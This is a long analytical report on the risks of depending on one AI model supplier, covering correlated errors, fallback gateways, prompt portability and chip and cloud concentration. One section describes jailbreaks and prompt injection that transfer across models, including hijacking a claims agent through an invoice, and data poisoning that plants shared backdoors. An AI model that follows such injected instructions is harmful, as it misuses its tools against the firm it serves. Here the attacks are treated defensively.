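Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no answer key. The company asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, both must have made an error. The method gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it cannot detect cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

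Adding many more models brings little. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, well short of the near certainty that nine independent judges would provide. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so the models may do better on clearer questions.

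The majority vote also did no better, or barely better, than the best model in these tests. In the study of Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, because weaker models that shared a mistake outvoted the best one. A company that knows which of its models is best for a task should usually follow that model and use the others to flag cases for a person to check.

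Which models a company puts in the group makes some difference to its error rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models answered 100 open-ended questions. It measured the similarity of two models' answers by how well file-compression software could shrink them together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. Models whose answers differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. The gain is modest, but the method costs little and requires no access to the models' weights. It also fits the advice in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) to measure diversity instead of inferring it from the number of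 providers.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who looks for a weakness that two models share can make them fail together more often than their accidental errors would suggest. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a model obey harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models they had not used in the search. GPT-4 complied with about half of the requests but Claude 2 with about 2%, so an attack that carries over to one model may fail on another.

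Attacks written in ordinary language seem to carry over to more models. In April 2025 HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, published a prompt template that looked like a configuration file. It reported that the template got past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers. Contestants in the public prompt-injection contest also found strategies that worked on several families of models.

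Developers can block a published attack within days, so these results are better evidence of how attacks spread than of which ones work today. They still matter to a customer with a fallback, because if a hidden instruction in an invoice hijacks the insurer's first model, switching to the second may not help. The fraudster can rent both models and test the invoice on each. Limits on what the assistant may do protect the insurer whichever model is running.

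Poisoned data can reach several developers at once because they collect much of their text from the same public websites. An attacker can plant a few hundred documents there without targeting a particular developer. A vote between the developers' models would fail if two of them had learned the same backdoor. Differences in filtering and training may keep a backdoor from surviving in more than one model, but there is little evidence on how often it would.

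### The case for one well-defended supplier

Under the theft formula, concentration can have an advantage. If the insurer can choose between one supplier with a 1% chance of a breach and two with a 2% chance each, using the single supplier carries about a quarter of the risk. It also leaves fewer copies to guard. Large suppliers can afford specialists who work around the clock, and they can install a fix once for all their customers. Smaller organisations often struggle even with basics such as replacing a gateway's default key.

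A large supplier is also a more rewarding target, which weakens this argument. In 2023 Chinese hackers used one stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. If the reported reviews that place OpenAI and Anthropic around the middle of RAND's scale are right, size does not guarantee strong AI security either.

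A customer should therefore compare actual suppliers instead of assuming that the biggest is safest. If an insurer's current supplier is well defended, adding a second one with weaker security can be a poor choice even at a low price. An insurer that runs its own poorly maintained server may reduce the risk of both theft and outage by moving everything to a single large supplier.

### The monoculture debate

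Farmers who plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied this idea to computing in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). More than nine in ten desktop computers then ran Microsoft's Windows, so a worm that exploited one flaw could spread to nearly all of them. The Slammer and Blaster worms had just done great damage this way. Geer and his colleagues argued that governments should prevent any operating system from running on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

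A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. Neither fact affects whether the report's argument is correct.

Critics replied that the comparison with crops was too simple. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that diversity helps against some attacks but not others. Many break-ins exploit careless settings, and a company can check its settings more easily if all its machines are alike. They favoured dealing with flaws in the software itself by keeping one system but varying each copy automatically, for example by placing programs at random addresses in memory. Other critics noted that a company with two operating systems has to maintain both, and that an attacker who wants only one way in can choose the weaker.

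Automatic variation is harder to achieve with AI models. Two copies of the same weights respond in nearly the same way, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the other. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one model faces this risk even if each agent has a different job.

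Much of the disagreement goes away when the effects on a single firm are separated from the effects on a whole industry. Suppose half of all insurers use one model developer and half use another. An outage at either developer stops only half the industry, and each insurer's files are still in one place. The industry gets much of the benefit that Geer and colleagues wanted without the extra risk of theft. But an insurer gains nothing by choosing the less popular developer, so the market may not produce this balance.

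Correlated errors also limit what an industry gains by using several suppliers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently at random. Some of those rejected were presumably poor candidates whom good recruiters would also have turned down. The rest were rejected everywhere because the models made the same errors, even though no employer had failed and no supplier had gone offline.

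## Using several model suppliers

To switch to a second model during an outage, the insurer must already have a gateway that can reach both models, tests showing that the second one can do the work, rules for when to switch, and practice in switching. The assistant may still behave differently after the switch, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

### When the first model stops answering

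A gateway accepts every request in one format and translates it for whichever model will receive it, so the insurer doesn't have to rewrite its application when it changes models. Before any outage, the insurer tests each candidate model on past claims with known answers and records in the gateway which models qualify for which tasks. A model might qualify to summarise files but fail at reading handwritten invoices.

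Suppose the first model goes down while a claims handler is waiting for a summary. A gateway could deal with it as follows, though the exact times are up to the insurer:

1. It waits ten seconds for an answer to begin, then tries the same model once more, since many faults are brief.
2. It picks the next model that has qualified for summaries and may receive customers' files. It sends the request with the instructions and tool descriptions that the insurer prepared for that model.
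3. It checks that the answer has all the required parts and that the model really opened the file. The handler gets the summary with a note that the fallback wrote it.
4. After several failures within a minute, it stops trying the first model, so that later requests don't each lose 20 seconds.
5. It sends the first model an occasional test request and moves work back gradually once the answers are reliable.

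An agent that can act needs another safeguard. If the first model failed just after sending a customer a letter, the second might send the letter again. The insurer can prevent this by giving each letter a number and having its mail software block a second letter with the same number.

Some failures produce no error. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent at the chip maker Infineon that looks up figures in component datasheets. Running it on several families of models through one LiteLLM gateway exposed six faults, two of them silent. In one, a setting meant to control the format of the final answer stopped the open-weight model Qwen from using any tools. Qwen still gave the right figures, but invented quotations from datasheets it had never opened. With the same fault, the insurer would have received fluent summaries of files the model hadn't read, probably with the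 wrong amounts, since a model could hardly guess what was on a customer's invoice.

The common format caused some of the trouble. Both faults with GPT-5.1 disappeared when Ye and Lin used OpenAI's own request format. Later in the study, a change to the server running Qwen broke its tool calls again, even though every request still returned a success code. A gateway should therefore use each supplier's native format where it can and log which tools the model used.

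Few firms seem to prepare this carefully. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five moves away from a retired model happened after the model had become unavailable. The share was higher when the model's developer had given less notice.

A regular drill shows whether a fallback still works. The insurer could block its first model for an hour each quarter. It could also send the fallback a few percent of its everyday work, which would reveal problems sooner but give a second developer customers' files even when the first model is working. Invented files avoid this and test the connection just as well, but they are less useful for judging the quality of the answers.

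### Four kinds of fallback

A fallback can be another model from the same developer, the same model through another cloud, a model from a second developer, or an open-weight model run on the firm's own machines. Each protects against different interruptions.

| Fallback | Developer's model withdrawn, as in June 2026 | Developer's own service down | Developer banned or bankrupt | First cloud down | New holder of the files |
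|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, same developer | Works | Usually fails | Fails | Works only if it runs elsewhere | None |
| Same model, another cloud | Fails | Usually works | Probably fails | Works | The second cloud |
| Second developer | Works | Works | Works | Works if it uses a different cloud | The second developer |
| Open-weight model, own machines | Works | Works | Works | Works | None |

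When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers in June, buying Fable through a second cloud did not help. Switching to the older Opus 4.8 did, and required no new contract or security review, but it was a poor substitute for some work. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a programming project that stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. This is one user's experience, and the suspended model had been out for three days.

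Using a second developer's models would also have kept the insurer operating in June, although OpenAI's newest model was then available only to approved partners. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was a harder test, because the department could no longer use Claude models through any cloud.

The last option gives the firm the most control. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Michael Pelosi of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who said after the suspension that an organisation should have sole access to "the off switch". Cohere competes with Anthropic and sells to firms that want this independence, so Pelosi has a commercial reason to stress the danger. A firm that can tolerate an occasional afternoon's outage may not need this option.

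A firm can also combine the four. Using the same model through another cloud is the best backup for ordinary technical failures, because the model's answers should hardly change. The firm could try that first and keep a second developer for the rarer cases in which the model itself is no longer available.

### How much a prompt loses on another model

Companies spend a long time adjusting their prompts, the standing instructions they give a model. Researchers have measured how well prompts work when reused on a different model. Some compare the results with those of the best prompt they could find for the new model, and others with those of an ordinary prompt.

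Reusing a prompt with a new model can give much worse results than adapting it to that model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) tested a prompt for GPT-4o on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, using short programming problems. Llama solved 68.7% of them with the original prompt and 79.9% with an adapted one. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, gained less from adaptation, going from 92.3% to 97.2%. To adapt the prompt, the researchers first found good prompts for both the old and new models on a set of practice tasks, then had GPT-5 describe how the two sets of prompts differed and rewrite the original prompt accordingly.

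Adapting a prompt to a new model can also make results worse. When the researchers moved only the planning agent of a four-agent system to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of the problems with the old prompt and 87.2% with the adapted one.

Compared with an ordinary prompt, one optimised for a different model is about as likely to help as to hurt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) transferred optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of reasoning about short texts, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports better results on chess puzzles, where 31 of 49 transfers helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. The prompt that most helped the model it was optimised for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models perform worse. Tuning a prompt heavily for one model may therefore make it harder to reuse with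 others, though this evidence comes from only one prompt.

The insurer's work is probably most similar to a test at Amazon in which models extracted product details, such as size and colour, from catalogue entries. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model finds. On Amazon's Nova Lite, a reused prompt scored 75.1%, an automatically adapted one 76.5% and one written by experts 76.6%. The part of a prompt that explains the task carried over well, but the parts that set the output format or follow one supplier's conventions needed changing.

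Those experts needed about 60 working days for each model. The automated method cut this to two days of human oversight, plus one to six days for the whole process. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the adapted prompt raised the score by only 0.6 points and more than tripled the cost of each request, from about 5 cents to 16. A firm should therefore test its old prompt on the fallback model before paying anyone to rewrite it.

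### Agents, rules and stored notes

Agents lose more than simple question-answering does because they also depend on the software that gives the model its tools and passes on the results. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested models on long tasks in several languages, using different agent software each time. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, Codex is OpenAI's, and GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

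| Model | Tasks completed in Claude Code | Tasks completed in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

A firm that had built its work around Codex would have done better with GLM-5.1 as its fallback than with Opus 4.8, even though Opus had the highest overall score. Rankings of individual models do not show which would be the better fallback.

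Fine-tuning a model makes it harder to replace. The new skills are stored in the model's weights, so a firm that switches models has to repeat the training from the original examples. The training can also tie a model to particular software. *DCAS* (2026) tested open-weight models fine-tuned for programming. One solved 49.7% of problems with one set of agent software and 20.4% with another. A second model's score fell from 52.6% to 8.4% because the new software could not read the format of its tool calls.

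Training a model on many formats may help it work in different agent software, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's developers report in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that their model performs steadily across such software, which they attribute to varied training data. In *DCAS*, a model trained on several formats still did far worse in two of the four programs.

Models also differ in how firmly they follow rules, and a company cannot find this out by asking them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role, memories and rules. They asked each model how it would handle pressure to break a rule, then applied such pressure in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. All three answered that they would comply with the rules. Their decisions in the scenarios differed by up to 3.3 percentage points, although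 some pairs of models showed no measurable difference.

A small test set would miss a difference that size. To detect a difference d between two models that are right a share p of the time, a common rule of thumb is that each needs about

n = 16·p(1−p) / d²

test cases. If both models are right about 90% of the time, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 144 cases, but detecting a 3.3-point difference takes about 1,300. The insurer could manage with somewhat fewer by giving both models the same cases. It might reasonably accept small differences in summaries and use the larger test only for decisions about payment.

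Notes an agent saved from earlier work may not carry over to a new model either. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this by having two small open-weight models store the same 48 invented histories in different ways, then swapping the models. Facts stored as records in a fixed format carried over almost perfectly. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by about 10 points when the models were swapped in one direction and fell by about 13 in the other. Most of the weakness of the free-form notes came from facts the first model never wrote down.

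Rewriting the notes could not restore the facts missing from them. Without the original history, repair never reached 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own notes. Repair using the original history succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories when switching models in one direction. A firm that wants to be able to switch should therefore keep the original histories, although this means storing more customer data that someone could steal.

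Many systems find relevant documents by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations that a separate model calculates. If the firm replaces that model, it has to recalculate all the embeddings. In Goyal and Ray's test, recalculating half of them gained only 5 points, compared with 12 for recalculating all of them, and the system gave no error message.

### What a fallback costs

The insurer has to retest its fallback whenever either developer changes a model or the insurer changes its own prompts. A firm with one supplier also has to do some of this testing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a commercial question-answering product whose owners had to replace the model about every 12 months because the old one was being retired. They used the old model's results as the standard for the new one. A firm can use the same tests to check whether a fallback is good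 enough, so a second supplier adds less testing than it first appears to.

Splitting the work can also lose the insurer a volume discount. If it spends $2 million a year at list prices and would get 15% off for giving everything to one developer, splitting costs it $300,000 a year (these figures are invented). Sending the fallback only occasional work keeps most of the discount. But developers often set low usage limits on small accounts and raise them as the customer spends more, so the fallback developer may reject most of the insurer's requests when it suddenly needs the capacity. Other firms may be switching to the same developer at the same time, so the insurer may have to pay to reserve capacity in advance.

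The insurer has to review a second developer's security separately and repeat the review from time to time. It has to check how long the developer keeps files, who can read them and which other companies receive them. Even a supplier used only as a fallback needs this review, because a file sent during a two-hour outage can leak as easily as any other.

If the fallback model is weaker, the insurer can give it less to do. During an outage, it might summarise files but leave payment recommendations for later. Limiting its tools also matters for security, because a fraudster who knew the fallback was easier to deceive could try to overload the first model to push work onto it. There seems to be no public case of this, but an insurer can guard against it by never giving the fallback more permissions than the first model.

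The gateway can also fail. In the earlier example, the insurer with two suppliers was without service for about 9.5 hours a year. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds almost nine hours, which nearly doubles the total. One that is down 1% of the time would make the arrangement less reliable than a single supplier without a gateway.

Running two copies of the gateway on separate machines reduces this risk, as long as the firm does not update both at once. A direct connection to one model that staff can turn on helps if both copies fail, but it requires storing an access key in another place. After the LiteLLM compromises, a firm has good reason to pin the gateway's version and set a spending limit on each key.

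### How many firms could switch

Surveys suggest that most large firms use several models. A chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, shows 81% of enterprises "running" three or more AI model families, up from 68%. Both figures match a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that 81% of the firms surveyed used three or more families "in testing or production". Some of Messer's 81% may therefore only have been testing a third family.

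The survey covered 100 senior managers at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The sample was not random, and the survey's publishers warn that it may overrepresent companies that are ahead in using AI. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in OpenAI.

By coincidence, two other surveys also found 81%, but for different questions. One, by the software company Dataiku, asked about plans. The other, by the firm ESG, is cited in IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026*. Records of actual use are better evidence than either survey. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports figures that the monitoring company Datadog collected from thousands of customers' systems.

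| Source | Who | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kahl and Xu | 100 managers at large companies | Three or more model families in testing or production | 81% |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers | Expect to rely on two or more suppliers in 2026 | 81% |
| ESG, cited by IBM | Organisations | Use three or more generative AI models | 81% |
| Datadog, reported by Knowles | Thousands of customers | Three or more models in production | 69% |

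Three models can all come from one developer, so the last two figures are weak evidence of the number of suppliers. Dataiku and IBM also sell software for managing many models, so they benefit if customers believe that everyone else uses several.

None of these surveys covered whether a firm could replace one model with another. Many firms choose different models for different jobs. Wang, Kahl and Xu found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. If a firm gives each of three suppliers a separate job, and each supplier is down 1% of the time independently of the others, at least one job is down for about 260 hours a year. With a single supplier, all three jobs would be down together for about 88 hours. Using separate suppliers makes a total stoppage much less likely, but each job is still down for about 88 hours a year.

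Not every firm wants several models. In a survey for *Change*, a report by Box, which sells document storage and AI tools, 44% of respondents called using several models the best way to expand AI, while 23% said they standardise on one.

### An open-weight model in reserve

The main expense of running an open-weight model is accelerators with enough memory for the weights. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is roughly

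billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

plus working space for the requests. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 54 gigabytes, so it fits on one accelerator with 80. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, needs 671 gigabytes even at eight bits each. That calls for a server with about eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators.

After its January 2026 price rise, Amazon charged about $40 an hour for such a server, or $350,000 a year. A firm can wait to rent one until it needs it, but may find none available during a large outage. Buying one typically cost $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025, before electricity and staff. A firm that wants protection against a broken server needs two. Running a smaller model on a single accelerator costs roughly an eighth as much.

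Since the insurer's files stay on its own machines, this kind of fallback doesn't have to add another outside company that could leak them. If it added no risk of theft, a fallback costing $400,000 a year would pay for itself once an outage cost about $5,100 an hour, compared with about $10,100 for a second developer in the earlier example. The $5,100 figure depends on the insurer keeping its own server well maintained.

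How much quality the insurer would lose depends on the task. In *PolyWorkBench*, the best result for GLM-5.1 in any agent software was 79%, compared with 92.3% for Opus 4.8. The gap was smaller for looking up figures in datasheets. Ye and Lin found that Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, got 24 or 25 of 25 answers right with its reasoning mode off, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25. With reasoning on, a fault in the serving software cut Qwen's average to 19.

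Messer writes that the gap in ability between open and closed models has nearly disappeared, while the gap in price is still enormous. But executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey said that total costs were converging. They could both be right about cost, because the price of a model's output doesn't include the staff and machines a firm needs to run the model itself. Messer is an entrepreneur who advises companies against depending on the leading developers. The *PolyWorkBench* results do not support his claim about ability on long tasks.

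Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and people disagree about whether Western firms should rely on them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and the model is now old, but in newer tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, the Chinese model Kimi K2 was also much easier to hijack than Claude Sonnet 5.

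Critics also fear hidden backdoors. Any downloaded model could contain one, but a firm may reasonably worry more about models from developers that a foreign government can pressure. A third concern is that a government could ban Chinese models. A firm would still have its copy of the weights but might no longer be allowed to run them. Defence contractors could face such a ban first.

Supporters reply that a downloaded model on a machine with no internet connection cannot send anything to China. This is a good answer to the fear of spying, though it does not apply to DeepSeek's own app, which stores users' data on Chinese servers and is banned from official devices by several governments. It does not answer the worry about hijacking, because an attacker can use an injected instruction to misuse whatever tools the agent has. A Chinese model that only summarises claims for a person to read is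 therefore a much smaller risk than one that can make payments.

Firms that want to avoid the dispute can use American open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. These models may perform worse on difficult work. Storing weights costs very little, so the insurer could test and keep one American and one Chinese model, then run whichever its customers and regulators will accept.

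## Using several clouds and kinds of chip

Storing a spare model costs very little, but running it requires accelerators, and software written for one kind of accelerator often doesn't work on another. A leading developer therefore has to do a lot of software work to add a second chip supplier.

### What ties a model to a chip

Any computer can store a model's weights, since they are numbers. The difficulty is in the programs that use them. Answering a request takes trillions of multiplications, and small programs called kernels control how the accelerator does them. Programmers tune each of the fastest kernels to a particular chip.

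Developers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA. Gambacorta and Shreeti note that CUDA comes only bundled with Nvidia's chips. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, which translates a general description of the model into instructions for the chip. Amazon and AMD have equivalents. General tools such as PyTorch can run one model on several kinds of chip, but the model often runs slowly until someone has tuned the kernels.

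| What differs | Example | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | A routine written in CUDA does not run on a TPU | Rewrite it and measure its speed |
| Number formats | Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate in a 4-bit floating-point format (FP4) that its older chips do not support | Convert the weights and retest the answers |
| Memory layout | A chip that handles numbers in blocks of 128 needs two blocks for a row of 130 | Rearrange the data to waste less space |
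| Memory size | A 671-gigabyte model needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, or four with 192 | Divide the model differently |
| Networking | Switches connect all 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, while each TPU is wired to its neighbours | Change how the chips exchange results |

Number formats can cause errors that are hard to notice. Many models calculate in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it can represent only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.002. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. In bf16 both round to 0.4004, while the 32-bit format fp32 keeps them distinct. If one part of a program uses bf16 and another uses fp32, the two parts can rank the tokens differently.

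Because of such rounding, a developer cannot expect a new chip to give exactly the same answers as the old one, and has to test whether the answers are equally good. By the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two models, detecting a one-point drop from 90% accuracy takes about 14,400 test cases on each chip. Some security checks also need adjusting. For example, Rinberg and colleagues' method for catching stolen weights reruns answers and looks for unlikely tokens, so it would have to allow for each chip's rounding.

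Training is harder to move than inference. A training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and small numerical errors can build up. The analyst Patrick Moorhead makes the same distinction in 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. He adds that only the largest AI companies can afford the work.

### What Anthropic gained from four kinds of chip

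Anthropic was running Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium in 2025, and has since added AMD GPUs. The software that assigns work among them took years of heavy investment, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The company says using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the most suitable one and makes Claude more resilient for customers.

The clearest gain is capacity, because a developer that can use several kinds of chip can buy from several makers when all of them are short of supply. Data centre capacity is usually measured by electricity use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports that the 3.5 gigawatts come on top of one gigawatt of TPUs due in 2026 and depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. In July 2026 Anthropic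 also agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Forlini reports that Anthropic also made deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, for more Nvidia GPUs.

Even with all this, Anthropic has little computing capacity to spare. The technology analyst Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These limits include the allowances in customers' payment plans, so a shortage of chips explains only some of them.

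The evidence for better bargaining power is weaker. Moorhead argues that a customer able to move work among four platforms can negotiate much harder, which could erode Nvidia's power to set prices. This is plausible, but nobody has published prices showing that Anthropic gets a discount because it can switch. Another analyst, Brad Gastwirth, expects little short-term threat to Nvidia because it still has advantages in performance, networking and software.

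Long contracts also limit how much Anthropic can use this power. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that the company owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity they deliver. The ability to switch helps most before Anthropic signs a contract. Afterwards, moving work from Google to Amazon saves little if Anthropic still has to pay Google.

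### Three bugs in August 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the trouble to three separate bugs.

| Bug | Where it appeared | Known extent | Start and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Anthropic's own service and, much less, Amazon's and Google's clouds | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September, later on the clouds |
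| A wrong setting produced out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not published | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault could discard the most likely token | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4; share not published | 25 or 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 |

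The first bug affected many more than 0.8% of users. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The errors came in clusters, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. If the errors had been independent, with a 0.8% chance for each message, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one error after 45 messages. The bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

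The third bug began with a mismatch between number formats. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because the model calculated probabilities in bf16 while the compiler converted some steps to fp32. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This fault appeared only with certain models and when the chip handled certain numbers of requests at once. It could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

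Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Running several platforms made diagnosis harder because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints did not point to a common cause. But the first bug was a routing mistake that could have happened with a single kind of chip, and Anthropic's tests had missed the decline in quality. Its privacy rules, which protected confidentiality, also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations and so slowed the work of restoring the system's integrity.

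Having several platforms also limited the damage, since the two TPU bugs did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. A customer able to switch from Anthropic's own service to either cloud could have avoided the bugs, but only if it had noticed that the answers were worse. Counting failed requests would not have revealed the drop in quality.

### OpenAI's contracts and their common suppliers

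OpenAI once depended on Microsoft's cloud but has since signed with many other companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The investor site's figures include optional amounts that OpenAI may never spend. The site lists $248 billion in contracts with Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together, of which $110 billion is Anthropic's and about $138 billion is OpenAI's. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon therefore hold about 94% of OpenAI's total. By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the contracts are about as concentrated as if OpenAI had split them equally among three suppliers.

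OpenAI also has an agreement for six gigawatts of AMD capacity. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI ordered 457 megawatts of AMD computing for six years from TensorWave, a specialist cloud company. That equals about 8% of the AMD plan (Nexithon Technologies, *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan*, 2026). TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed, so it must grow about thirteenfold by early 2028 to deliver. AMD also granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which gives OpenAI a financial reason, apart from chip quality, to favour AMD.

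鲍 reports in *Anthropic自研芯片落子* that OpenAI is also developing its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chip designer Broadcom. Broadcom helps develop Google's TPUs too, so trouble at Broadcom could reduce the supply of both. The overlap between the different chips is even greater in manufacturing.

| Chip available to OpenAI | Main factory | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | TSMC | High-bandwidth memory |
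| AMD GPUs | TSMC | High-bandwidth memory |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC | High-bandwidth memory |
| Jalapeño | TSMC, according to press reports | High-bandwidth memory |
| Cerebras | TSMC | Built into the processor |

Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses, also come from TSMC and carry high-bandwidth memory. Cerebras, a US chip maker that signed a contract with OpenAI in January 2026, avoids the memory suppliers but still depends on TSMC. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) names TSMC, Marvell and Intel as companies that have supplied chips for Amazon's data centres. Marvell designs chips but has no advanced factory of its own, so it is not an alternative to TSMC.

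The contracts can substitute for one another if a cloud fails, a chip has a design flaw, or one chip maker raises its prices. They offer little protection if TSMC stops production. Anthropic may soon spread this risk a little. It is designing an inference chip that Samsung would make, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026). Samsung has its own advanced factories and also makes high-bandwidth memory.

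A contract can also fail before it provides any computing. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. Another contract with the British company Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that nobody has found yet. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, notes that either side can cancel a SpaceX contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Developers should count only capacity that is already running when deciding whether they could survive the loss of a supplier.

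### Distant sites and idle machines

Spreading machines across regions protects a service from local disasters, provided that the other sites can take over the work. If n equal sites must be able to handle all requests after losing one, the developer needs extra capacity of

1/(n − 1)

of its normal requirement. Two sites need 100% extra and five need 25%.

A full reserve across five equal sites would have added about $600 million to the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Without it, losing one site would have cut off about a fifth of the service and roughly $730,000 an hour in revenue. The reserve would have paid for itself only if a site had been down for more than 34 days in those six months. This estimate ignores customers who leave for good after an outage, but it helps explain why a developer might not keep so many machines idle.

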